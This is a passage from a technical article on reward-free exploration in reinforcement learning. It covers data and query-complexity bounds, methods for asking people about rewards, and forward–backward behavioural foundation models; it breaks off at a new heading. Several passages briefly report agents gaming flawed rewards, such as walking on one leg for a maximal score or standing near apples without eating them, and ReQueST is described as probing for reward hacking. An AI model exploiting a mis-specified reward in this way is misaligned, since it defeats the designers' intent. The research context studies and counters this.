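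To learn for one reward, the agent needs only an average over the next states, but to handle any reward it needs the whole distribution. Jin and colleagues attribute the usual factor of $S$ to transitions *from* many states and the second factor to transitions *to* many states.

They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the second factor, with a lower bound of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ for dynamics that are the same at every step. Li and colleagues conjectured another factor of $H$ for dynamics that may change from step to step, and Ridel and Cohen proved it in 2026. In their construction, the agent chooses how long to wait at the start before it moves down a branching tree to one of roughly $S$ leaves. Each action at a leaf leads to one of roughly $S$ end states, with nearly equal probabilities that depend on when the agent arrives. This creates about $SH$ separate learning problems, and each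 episode can provide information about only one of them.

A later reward may be given only for reaching one particular leaf at one particular time, so the agent must solve every puzzle in advance. Each puzzle takes about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The $H^2$ factor arises because the agent stays in its end state and collects that state's reward for the rest of the episode, which multiplies the effect of any mistake at the leaf. Solving all of the roughly $SH$ puzzles therefore takes about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The algorithm of Ménard and colleagues already achieves this rate, so only the constants and logarithmic factors can be improved.

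### What a list costs

To be right about all of 1,000 rewards with 90% probability, it is enough to be right about each one with 99.99% probability, and that extra certainty costs only a logarithm. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a lower bound that joins the cases in the table. For a large enough list of $M$ rewards, it is

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log M\}.$$

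A list becomes as expensive as an open reward only when it has about $e^S$ entries, which for 100 states is roughly $10^{43}$.

Earlier guarantees for a fixed set were much weaker at moderate accuracy than the table suggests, because they contain a second term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With the example's numbers, that term is about $8\times10^{18}$ episodes in Li and colleagues' guarantee. Ridel and Cohen cut it to $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$, or 32 billion episodes, which is still four times as many as it takes to prepare for any reward. Their term drops below the main term only when $\epsilon$ is less than $1/(SH)$, which is 0.0005 here.

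In September 2026, Chen and Zhang removed the second term for an agent that is allowed to consult the list while it explores. Their agent keeps one model of the dynamics for all the rewards. For each reward, it calculates an optimistic and a cautious estimate of what its current policies can earn, and the gap between the two shows how much it still has to learn about pursuing that reward. In each phase it picks rewards to pursue at random, then multiplies each reward's weight by $e^{\text{gap}/H}$ so that it picks rewards with large gaps more often. For 1,000 rewards and a 10% chance of failure, the logarithms in their proven bound multiply the 80 million by more than 300,000. That factor may come more from the method of proof than from the problem itself.

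Many designers don't need a list because they only adjust the weights of a few fixed terms. For this case, *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu and Braverman, 2020) gives a data requirement of about $\min\{d,S\}\cdot SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of objectives and the weights chosen later can be anything. The gridworld's reward is a weighted sum of this kind, with one term for each combination of hunger and thirst. Preparing for every possible set of four weights should therefore take about four times as much data as preparing for a single reward, rather than 64 times.

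### The break-even

If every new reward means learning afresh, $k$ rewards cost $k\cdot SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Setting this equal to the cost of preparing for any reward gives

$$k\cdot\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}=\frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=S,$$

the crossover that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* also gives. In the example, full reward-free exploration pays after about 100 rewards. Exploring for any weighting of $d$ terms pays after about $d$ rewards, and exploring for a list pays after about $\log M$, which is seven for a list of 1,000.

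By this count, full reward-free exploration would have used more data than it saved for the experts in the gridworld study, who tried about four rewards each in an environment with 64 states. Exploration for any four weights would have used roughly as much data as it saved. Automated searches try many more rewards, but their robots have continuous states, so there is no $S$ to compare the number of rewards with.

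### How far to trust it

The calculation overstates how much data a designer needs if she revises the reward as she goes, because she can keep her old data. The dynamics haven't changed, so every recorded step is still valid. If the new reward sends the agent to places it already knows, the revision may need no new episodes at all, and the break-even then comes later than $S$, perhaps much later. How much the old data helps depends on where the old rewards led the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that data gathered for one task may under-explore regions that matter only to another, and a revision that corrects a badly wrong reward is likely to send the agent to such a region.

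The formulas also describe the worst environment of a given size, and most are easier. If every action always had the same result, an agent in the example could learn each of the 8,000 combinations of state, action and step from a single try, so 8,000 episodes would be enough for every reward. The extra factor of $S$ assumes that an action may lead almost anywhere. In the gridworld, an action has at most two possible results, because only the agent's thirst is left to chance. The extra factor should therefore be closer to 2 than to 64, which would bring the break-even point much nearer. But an agent with a known reward can also benefit from an easy environment, for instance by ignoring regions that are clearly useless to it, so it is hard to say in general which way the comparison moves.

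A more basic difficulty is that Li and colleagues require the rewards in a fixed set to be independent of the data, while designers who work by trial and error choose each reward after seeing what the last one did. The fixed-set guarantee, which needs less data, still holds if every reward they try was in the original set, because it covers the whole set at once, however they choose from it. It doesn't cover a reward they think of only after watching the agent. Many revisions are of this kind, so this guarantee is least dependable for the designers who revise most. They can collect the extra data needed for the full guarantee, which allows for rewards chosen in response to earlier results, or decide in advance to change only the weights on known terms.

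Li and colleagues use the same exploration procedure for both guarantees, and only the required number of episodes differs. A team could therefore collect enough data for a list first, then collect the larger dataset if the list proves too narrow.

Counting episodes also overlooks cases in which nobody can collect more data later. *PAC Guarantees* mentions a clinical trial that researchers later reanalyse for outcomes they hadn't specified, and a regulator who audits a system against several safety criteria after the data are in. In such cases, broad coverage can be worth the extra episodes even for just a second reward, because without it the new question would go unanswered.

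### Which revisions the data serve

Some of the causes of revision described earlier leave the dynamics unchanged. If the proxy was wrong, the designer can write a better one and compute a new policy from the same data. The designer can do the same if a passenger now cares more about comfort than speed, or if the price of fuel changes. The recommender that shifts its users' tastes is an exception, because tastes that respond to its actions are part of the dynamics. It could learn how they respond only by trying to change them.

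The agent has to explore again if the environment changes, such as when someone moves the food, or if its records omit something a new reward depends on. For example, if the robot that scratched a patient's arm had recorded only the positions of its own arm, no later reward could penalise the robot for the force it used.

The guarantee covers some corrections but becomes less precise for them. If the designer of the car that earns one point per kilometre raises its collision penalty from −50 to −500, rescaling the reward to the range from 0 to 1 makes the same $\epsilon$ about ten times as coarse in kilometres. Keeping the old precision would have taken about 100 times as many episodes, because the number needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. Knox and colleagues' findings on crash risk suggest that designers should expect to make such corrections.

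All these guarantees for an open reward also require the designer to supply the reward as a formula. Sometimes the agent gets only noisy samples of it, such as whether a user clicked on a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed then keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of rewards, so no finite dataset is enough for all possible rewards.

### Less need for hints

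These results also imply that a sparse reward no longer has to guide exploration, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. Suppose the only reward lies at the end of a corridor where the agent must choose correctly among four actions 20 times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. A reward-free explorer seeks out the far end because that area is unfamiliar. Once the data capture the dynamics, the planner can work backwards from a single reward as easily as from a dense one.

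A designer could then write a reward that only counts steps without hunger, [0, 0, 1, 1], and leave out the bonus for not being thirsty that kept some agents at the water. That removes one reason for shaping, but designers may still do it, as most of the gridworld experts did without needing to. The argument also depends on a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy in the model, which is easy with 64 states. In a large environment, the planner may itself be a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains inside the model. A sparse reward could be hard for it to find there too, although training in a model uses only computation.

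## How many questions must people answer once the environment is known?

An agent that has to learn its reward function as well as the environment's dynamics usually needs little extra data. Jin and colleagues point out that thorough exploration already tries every action in every significant state many times, so an agent that receives a reward each time gets enough of them to learn the reward function. This applies when the environment supplies the rewards, as a video game does with its score. If a person has to supply them, each one takes a few seconds of her attention.

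In the example with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, learning a single reward took about 80 million episodes, or 1.6 billion steps. A person who took three seconds to judge each step would need about 150 years. But there are only 8,000 combinations of state, action and step, and if she never made a mistake, she would have to judge each one only once, which would take under seven hours. Most real environments have far too many combinations to judge them all, so the agent has to choose what to ask and infer the rest. Its query complexity is the number of questions it needs to reach a stated accuracy.

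### Explore first, then ask everything at once

Kong and Yang proved that this number can be small compared with the amount of exploration. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent explores without a reward and stores every state it visits and every action it takes.
2. For each step of the episode, the program picks $N$ of the stored state–action pairs to ask about.
3. A person receives the whole list and marks each action as good or bad.
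4. The program fits a function $f$ that predicts how likely she is to call an action good. Actions for which $f$ is above one half get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The agent plans with these rewards and the stored data.

If somebody wants a different task later, people answer a new list of questions about the same data and the agent doesn't explore again.

To fill the list, the program considers all the functions $f$ that the designer thinks possible, a set called $\mathcal F$. Two of these functions may nearly agree on every pair already on the list and still disagree about another pair $z$. The largest possible disagreement is

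$$b(z)=\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\ |f(z)-f'(z)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z'\ \text{on the list}}\big(f(z')-f'(z')\big)^2\le\beta^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ allows for mistakes in the answers. The program adds the pair with the largest $b$ and repeats. Suppose $f$ is a weighted sum of features, and the list has nine questions about hard braking alone and one about changing lanes alone. The possible disagreement is then $\beta/\sqrt 9$ for hard braking and $\beta/\sqrt 1$ for changing lanes, so of these two, the program asks about changing lanes next.

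The formula uses only the pairs on the list, not the answers. The person can therefore receive all the questions at once and answer them whenever she likes, or share them with colleagues. However, a surprising answer can't lead to a follow-up question.

### What the bound depends on

The method needs the person to be right more often than not about every action, by a fixed margin $\Delta$. If she is right at least 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.3. With $d$ features, $N$ questions leave about $N/d$ for each feature, and $\beta$ grows roughly like $\sqrt d$. The remaining disagreement is therefore about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{N/d}=d/\sqrt N$, which falls below $\Delta$ once $N$ reaches about $d^2/\Delta^2$. The reward may differ from step to step, so the program makes a separate list for each of the $H$ steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

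$$\frac{H\,d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For more general functions, a measure of the complexity of $\mathcal F$ takes the place of $d$. With 10 features and 20 steps, $Hd^2$ is 2,000. Kong and Yang treat the margin as a constant, but it has a large effect:

| The person is right at least | Δ | Questions, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 22,000 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 200,000 |
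| 55% | 0.05 | 800,000 |

Neither the accuracy $\epsilon$ of the final policy nor the number of states appears in the formula. The accuracy doesn't matter because each reward is either 0 or 1, so the program can learn it exactly. In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, for example, a person could judge each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, calling the fed ones good. If each answer is right 80% of the time, a majority of nine answers is right 98% of the time. When all four majorities are right, the program has exactly the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], so it needs no more answers for a policy within a hundredth of a step of the best than for one within two steps. If each answer is right only 55% of the time, reaching the same 98% takes about 420 answers per combination.

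The number of questions is independent of the number of states only if a few features describe the reward. Otherwise, each state-action pair needs its own weight, so the example with 100 states and four actions has $d=400$. The formula then gives more than 3 million questions, even before dividing by $\Delta^2$. Asking nine times about each of the 8,000 combinations would take only 72,000 questions.

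Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulation with two steps per episode, five features and a margin of 0.05. Finding a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 questions chosen by the method, or about 200 drawn at random from the stored data. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 chosen questions, far fewer than the bound of 20,000 given by the formula. Accuracy did depend on the number of questions here, because the program had not yet got every reward right. The environment had at most 70 different state–action pairs, so 70 questions were enough to ask about each one once.

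### When the answers don't fit the assumptions

Few people could be clearly right about every action, because some actions are borderline. Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker condition that allows borderline actions as long as no policy meets them often. The bound on the number of questions then depends on accuracy and on the size of the environment again. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by at least 16. The bound also exceeds the number of steps the agent recorded, so it no longer guarantees any saving.

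Part of this difficulty is artificial, because an action the person calls good 51% of the time gets a reward of 1, while one she calls good 49% of the time gets 0. Someone so undecided probably doesn't care much which of the two the agent does, so mistakes about borderline actions should matter less in practice than in the theorem.

A designer who doesn't know the margin $\Delta$ can have the program try 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, until every fitted value is far enough from one half. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of questions. The method also extends to rewards with several evenly spaced levels, but the person's average rating must then be far enough from every boundary between levels. With steps of one tenth, the boundaries are 0.1 apart, so $\Delta$ is below 0.05 even for a rating midway between two boundaries, and $1/\Delta^2$ is over 400.

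The right function must also be in $\mathcal F$. If the features don't distinguish lava from dirt and one stored cell in ten is lava, the program treats the occasional "bad" answer as a mistake and rewards the agent for crossing every cell, no matter how many questions people answer.

Repeating questions also helps only if the mistakes are random. If viewers share a bias, like the raters in the BIRD study who were too generous to robot arms, asking more viewers increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer. The theorem defines the true reward as whatever the person says more than half the time. A person can also answer consistently and still mislead the agent. For instance, if she calls every act of drinking good, the agent again has a reason to stay at the water.

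Some people answer more reliably than others, and a program can try to learn who they are. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the reliability of several trainers during learning and asked them about the actions the agent was least sure of. In preliminary results, agents learned faster in most tasks. The tasks included three simple games and controlling blood glucose in a diabetes simulator.

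### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) adapted the two-phase method to comparisons in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first learns the dynamics without a reward. It then looks for pairs of policies whose expected feature totals differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs each policy once. A person compares the resulting trajectories only after these runs are finished. The agent fits a reward to the person's answers with the Bradley–Terry model and plans with that reward. The same recorded pairs can be reused to learn any other reward that is a weighted sum of the same features.

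An earlier method collected new trajectories and new answers together in every round, so people had to stay available throughout and answer as many questions as there were pairs of trajectories. Leaving out the horizon and some constants, the two methods need

$$\underbrace{\frac{S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{earlier method}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{Zhan and colleagues}}$$

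comparisons. The number of states $S$ and actions $A$ now affects only how much the agent explores. Accuracy matters again because the reward can be any number, not just 0 or 1, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many comparisons.

The factor $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest total reward a trajectory can have. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better of two trajectories 99.3% of the time when their rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% when they differ by 6. Telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons, but a couple of dozen are enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. With 100 states, four actions, 10 features and a largest total of 1, the new method needs about 155 times fewer comparisons than the earlier one. With a largest total of 5, $\kappa^2d^2$ is about 2.3 million and $S^2Ad$ is 400,000, so the saving is only about 15%. The exact size of a large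 gap matters for rare disasters because it determines how much risk the agent will accept.

As a remedy, Zhan and colleagues propose asking people to compare two actions in the same state. One wrong action usually lowers the total reward much less than a wholly bad trajectory does, so the gaps are smaller and the answers more informative. But the person now has to imagine how well each action would turn out if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. The method also learns which actions are better without learning a reward function, so what it learns is less useful if the environment changes.

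Later work tries to keep the guarantees with methods that are easier to run. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect trajectories with randomised exploration, which takes less computation than the usual optimistic methods. They then choose informative comparisons in batches that several people can answer in parallel. For language models, which have no dynamics to explore, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method with a problem-specific bound on the number of labels that is close to the best possible. The bound again requires the gaps in reward to be limited, and its constant depends on that limit.

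### Asking only what could change the policy

A program can ask even fewer questions by ignoring parts of the reward that don't affect what the agent should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The map contains a cherry, an apple, a pear and some corn, and the robot has only four moves. Only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry but don't reach the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

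Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and compute a good policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference, then update the distribution.

Anything that both policies visit equally often, such as the cherry, cancels out of the difference between their returns. Suppose one route adds the apple and the other adds the corn, and the robot's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 for the apple's value and 1 for the corn's. The variance of the difference is $9+1=10$. Learning the apple's exact value would reduce the variance to 1, while learning the corn's would reduce it only to 9, so the robot asks about the apple first.

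In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips. After 20 questions, Lindner and colleagues measured how much reward each policy lost compared with one trained on the true reward:

| How the program chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
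| To learn most about the best policy (IDRL) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The second method did no better than random choice because it asked about the whole corridor, including parts that didn't help improve the policy. IDRL's lead was smaller on eight standard robot tasks, each with 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned faster on average, but it was no better than random choice on some tasks and worse on a few. It also needs about 80 hours on a graphics processor for each of these tasks, compared with 20 for the simpler methods.

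The number of questions IDRL saves depends on the environment staying the same. If someone removes a wall and the robot can now reach the pear, it has to ask about the pear. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained this way may not carry over well to new environments. A designer who expects changes might prefer to ask more questions to cover a broader list, as Kong and Yang do.

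### Something worth comparing

An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls over, so a person comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring one. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before anyone watches it. While exploring, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen, measured by the distance to the $k$-th nearest one. The usual loop of reward modelling then begins, but unlike Kong and Yang's agents, this one keeps exploring while the questions continue. Each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards of all stored steps so that the agent can keep using its old experience.

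After a script answered 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's agents walked or ran as well as agents trained on the true reward in three simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues' method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, didn't match that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to the older method improved it on two of the three tasks, so PEBBLE's advantage didn't come only from its other changes. The four-legged robot also learned more from clips of several steps than from single steps. This is a reason for caution about Kong and Yang's questions, which show one action at a time.

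Lee and colleagues also answered some questions themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, though nobody ran the two methods side by side. In another task, an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both.

### Chosen questions against random ones

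Choosing questions carefully doesn't always help. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE's program did better with questions whose answers it couldn't predict confidently, but on the two simpler robots random questions worked just as well. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measured the effect in a simulated human–robot system. To predict preferences with 10% error, the program needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen for the information they should provide, or 413 chosen by a new method called boundary lookahead. As the number of reward features increased, the information-based method eventually needed more questions than random choice.

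Most of these questions went to distinguishing options with nearly equal rewards. On test pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached the same 10% error after about 50 questions. This fits Kong and Yang's theory, in which a wider margin greatly reduces the number of questions needed. It also suggests that a designer who can tolerate mistakes between nearly equal options may need far fewer questions than the headline figures.

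Questions the program is uncertain about may also be hard for people to answer. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore favours pairs of clips with clearly different motion, which people can compare easily. *Asking Smarter Questions* adds to each question an explanation of which features to consider. Its method for choosing questions beat a standard one by up to 30.8% in simulation when the program could ask only a few.

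### Questions about things that haven't happened

All these methods ask about behaviour the agent has actually shown, so it has to crash before anyone can tell it that crashing is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have it ask about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the dynamics from recorded data. It then uses the model to construct four kinds of trajectory:

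- ones on which several reward models disagree, because the answers are likely to change the predictions;
- ones with a high predicted reward, to expose reward hacking before the agent acts on it;
- ones with a low predicted reward, to check what the model regards as dangerous;
- ones unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward models. She can stop when the trajectories the models rate as good look good to her, and the ones they are uncertain about are hard for her to judge too.

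In one test, Reddy and colleagues used a navigation task with a trap in the corner opposite the agent's starting point. Agents trained only on answers about their own behaviour never learned about the trap, and they failed 75% of the time when started next to it. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. But the answers came from a program with access to the true reward, and the researchers had designed the task so that questions about imagined behaviour would help. ReQueST also succeeded there only when its questions could cover positions the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, it did best when its questions kept strictly to realistic trajectories. Unrealistic ones can be hard for a person to interpret.

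The agent may also meet real dangers while it gathers data for the dynamics model, which in these experiments it did by acting at random. The same data can be reused for many later tasks, so the accidents need not be repeated for each one. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, avoided most of the accidents by having people do the exploring. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours steering through a simulated 3D arena with three apples and an unfenced edge. The program learned from these recordings to predict the camera images, and used its predictions to generate video clips. Contractors then spent 10 hours drawing curves that showed how good each moment of a clip was.

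The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one. A conventional agent with the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe.

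Answering questions took one hour for every 16 hours of exploration. About 250 of the 700 curves would have been enough, since performance hardly improved after that. The form of the answers mattered more than their number. When people used the simple labels good, neutral and unsafe instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. But the curves gave more reward the closer the agent came to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. The researchers fixed this by adding a hand-written bonus for eating.

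The method also depends on people recognising danger in a video, ideally before it is too late. When an agent approaches a cliff edge, they can mark its last few steps as increasingly bad. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, people see no such warning, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that such a robot could practise with plastic cups, in the hope that its model of how they fall also applies to porcelain.

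## Does learning without a reward work in large environments?

A robot with dozens of joints has too many possible states to list in a table, so researchers use neural networks instead. In one approach, they train a network on data without rewards so that it can return a policy for a new reward almost immediately, with no further training. They call such a network a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with language models that handle many tasks after one long training run. In another approach, they train a network to predict the result of each action, then use it to search for good actions once the reward is known. Neither approach has guarantees as strong as those for small environments, so the evidence for both comes mostly from experiments.

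### Storing what each policy collects

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaced expected visits to states with expected totals of features, which makes the idea usable when there are too many states to list. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted feature totals it can expect:

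$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w .$$

A network learns $\psi$ the way it would learn values, by training each prediction to match the current features plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Evaluating the policy under a new reward then takes one dot product of two short vectors.

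For example, suppose a delivery robot tracks two features, parcels delivered and units of charge used. It has stored two policies. On average, the fast one delivers 10 parcels and uses 8 units of charge, while the slow one delivers 6 parcels and uses 2 units.

| Reward per parcel and per unit of charge | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 1 and −1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

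If electricity doubles in price, the robot switches to the slow policy without any training. It can also compare the stored policies in every state and take the action with the highest score under any of them. This rule, called generalised policy improvement, does at least as well as the best stored policy and sometimes better, for instance by driving fast on flat ground and slowly uphill. But the robot may still miss a policy it never stored, such as one that delivers 9 parcels for 4 units and would score 5 under the new prices.

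Universal successor features avoid the search through stored policies. A single network takes the weights $w$ as input and learns the best policy for each of many random choices of $w$. The features still limit which rewards the network can handle, because no weights on parcels and charge can express a dislike of noise. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) showed that some guarantees still hold when the features don't fit the reward exactly. In Di Ventura and colleagues' version, a misfit of at most $m$ per step raises the possible loss by up to $2m/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a misfit of 0.01, that is 2 points in total.

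### Learning the features too

In successor features, somebody has to choose $\phi$ or train it separately. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replaced this step with two networks that learn together. Each network returns a vector of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the backward network $B(s',a')$ describes how the agent can get to a given place. The task vector $z$, also $d$ numbers long, selects a policy:

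$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z .$$

Training aims to make the product $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')$ equal to the discounted number of visits to $(s',a')$ under $\pi_z$, divided by how common that pair is in the data. Each update has four parts:

1. Draw a random $z$, a recorded step from $(s,a)$ to a next state $s_1$, and an unrelated recorded pair $(s',a')$.
2. Raise the predicted visits to $(s,a)$ itself, since the agent is there now.
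3. Find the action that $\pi_z$ would take in $s_1$, and predict the visits to $(s',a')$ from there.
4. Move the prediction for $(s',a')$ from $(s,a)$ towards $\gamma$ times that number.

No reward appears in any of this. When one arrives, the program averages $B$ over the recorded data, weighting each pair by its reward:

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{(s',a')}\big[r(s',a')\,B(s',a')\big].$$

A policy's value is its visits multiplied by the rewards, so the value of $\pi_z$ is $F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$. If the agent sets $z=z_r$, $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the highest value under $\pi_z$ itself. No single change of action could improve this policy, so it is optimal by the Bellman equation.

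Compressing a reward to $d$ numbers loses information. Suppose a robot's data contain a kitchen, a hall and a bathroom equally often, and $d$ is 2, with $B$ equal to (1, 0) in the kitchen, (0.5, 0.5) in the hall and (0, 1) in the bathroom. A reward of 3 for the kitchen gives the task vector (1, 0). But if a designer wants the robot to keep out of the hall and sets rewards of +1, −2 and +1 for the three rooms, the task vector is (0, 0). Every action then scores zero, just as it would if she had given no reward.

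Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. With enough dimensions, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. It also handled tasks those agents couldn't, such as reaching a target while avoiding places the researchers declared forbidden only after training. In one maze, an agent using 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, because a short vector blurs differences in reward between neighbouring cells.

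They also proved that an average error of $\epsilon$ in the visit predictions lowers the total reward by at most $3\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward. This guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very accurate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the predictions average 100, and the highest possible total is 100 times the largest reward. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of that total, the average error must be no more than about 0.033, or 1/3,000 of the average prediction.

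### A humanoid with 45 rewards

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied the forward–backward method to a simulated human body with 358 state variables and 69 controls. Unguided exploration is unlikely to produce useful movements in such a body, so they added 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people and trained another network to distinguish the recorded movements from the simulated ones. Policies received a bonus for movements that this network couldn't distinguish from the recordings. They trained the resulting model, Meta Motivo, for 30 million simulation steps without any task reward.

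The researchers then gave it 45 reward functions and 50 poses to reach. For comparison, they trained a standard algorithm, TD3, from scratch on every reward and every pose.

| Method | Average total reward | Poses reached | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, retrained for each task | 250 | 98% | not given |
| Meta Motivo, larger version | 180 | 66% | not given |
| Planner with the true simulator | 179 | 73% | at least 30 minutes |
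| Meta Motivo | 152 | 48% | 12 seconds |
| Diffuser, a planner with a learned model | 85 | 14% | about 5 hours |

Averaged over the tasks, Meta Motivo earned 61% of TD3's reward, and the larger version earned 72%. The TD3 figures are the best of five runs, so the standard is somewhat strict. But TD3 needs a separate run for each of the 45 rewards, which would take 1.35 billion steps in total if every agent used the same 30 million.

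The gap in reward also overstates the gap in behaviour. Fifty people compared clips of the two methods and judged that they succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The rewards didn't measure how natural the movement was, and TD3 had no other information about it. Meta Motivo also learned from motion recordings, which supplied part of what the designers had left out of the rewards. This benefit has little to do with postponing the reward.

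### Which rewards fit into the vector

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) conclude that the answer is mostly no. They prove that an exact forward–backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. The four-by-four Hungry-Thirsty gridworld would need 384 dimensions, and a robot with continuous states would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values will be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

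They also found that training is difficult because $F$ has to predict the visits of policies that $F$ itself defines, so every update changes what it has to predict. The usual proof that such updates converge doesn't apply, though they may still converge. In a test environment with only three states, the method still had noticeable errors after 100,000 updates.

Their alternative, one-step forward–backward, predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data. In the three-state environment, its errors became negligible within 40,000 updates. Across ten groups of benchmark tasks, its average score was 1.4 times that of the original method, which it beat on eight. Much of the gain came from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645.

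However, this method improves on the data-collecting policy only once. Suppose an agent can turn left for a guaranteed reward of 1, or turn right and choose among four doors, one of which hides a reward of 3. If the data come from random behaviour, turning right looks worth 0.75, because the prediction is based on picking a door at random. The agent therefore turns left, although it would get 3 if it planned both choices.

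Di Ventura and colleagues computed each kind of error exactly in a gridworld with 104 states. Universal successor features lost reward because their features didn't fit the reward function, while the forward–backward method lost it mainly because it predicted state visits imprecisely. The total errors were of similar size. The gridworld is tiny, but the result gives some reason to doubt that any one design will remove the problem.

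In larger environments, the choice of features can matter as much as the data. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features simply to predict the features of the next few states. Left alone, this objective makes the features of different states more and more alike, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps them distinct. They compared the result, RLDP, with forward–backward on the same recorded data:

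| Task | Untrained features | Forward–backward | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, flip | 132 | 977 | 493 |
| Two-legged robot, walk | 194 | 779 | 780 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 191 | 567 | 733 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 114 | 425 | 457 |

Neither method was consistently better across all 16 tasks. RLDP did worse than the other method on flips, and a designer could not have predicted this from the reward-free training.

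### A better fit can give a worse policy

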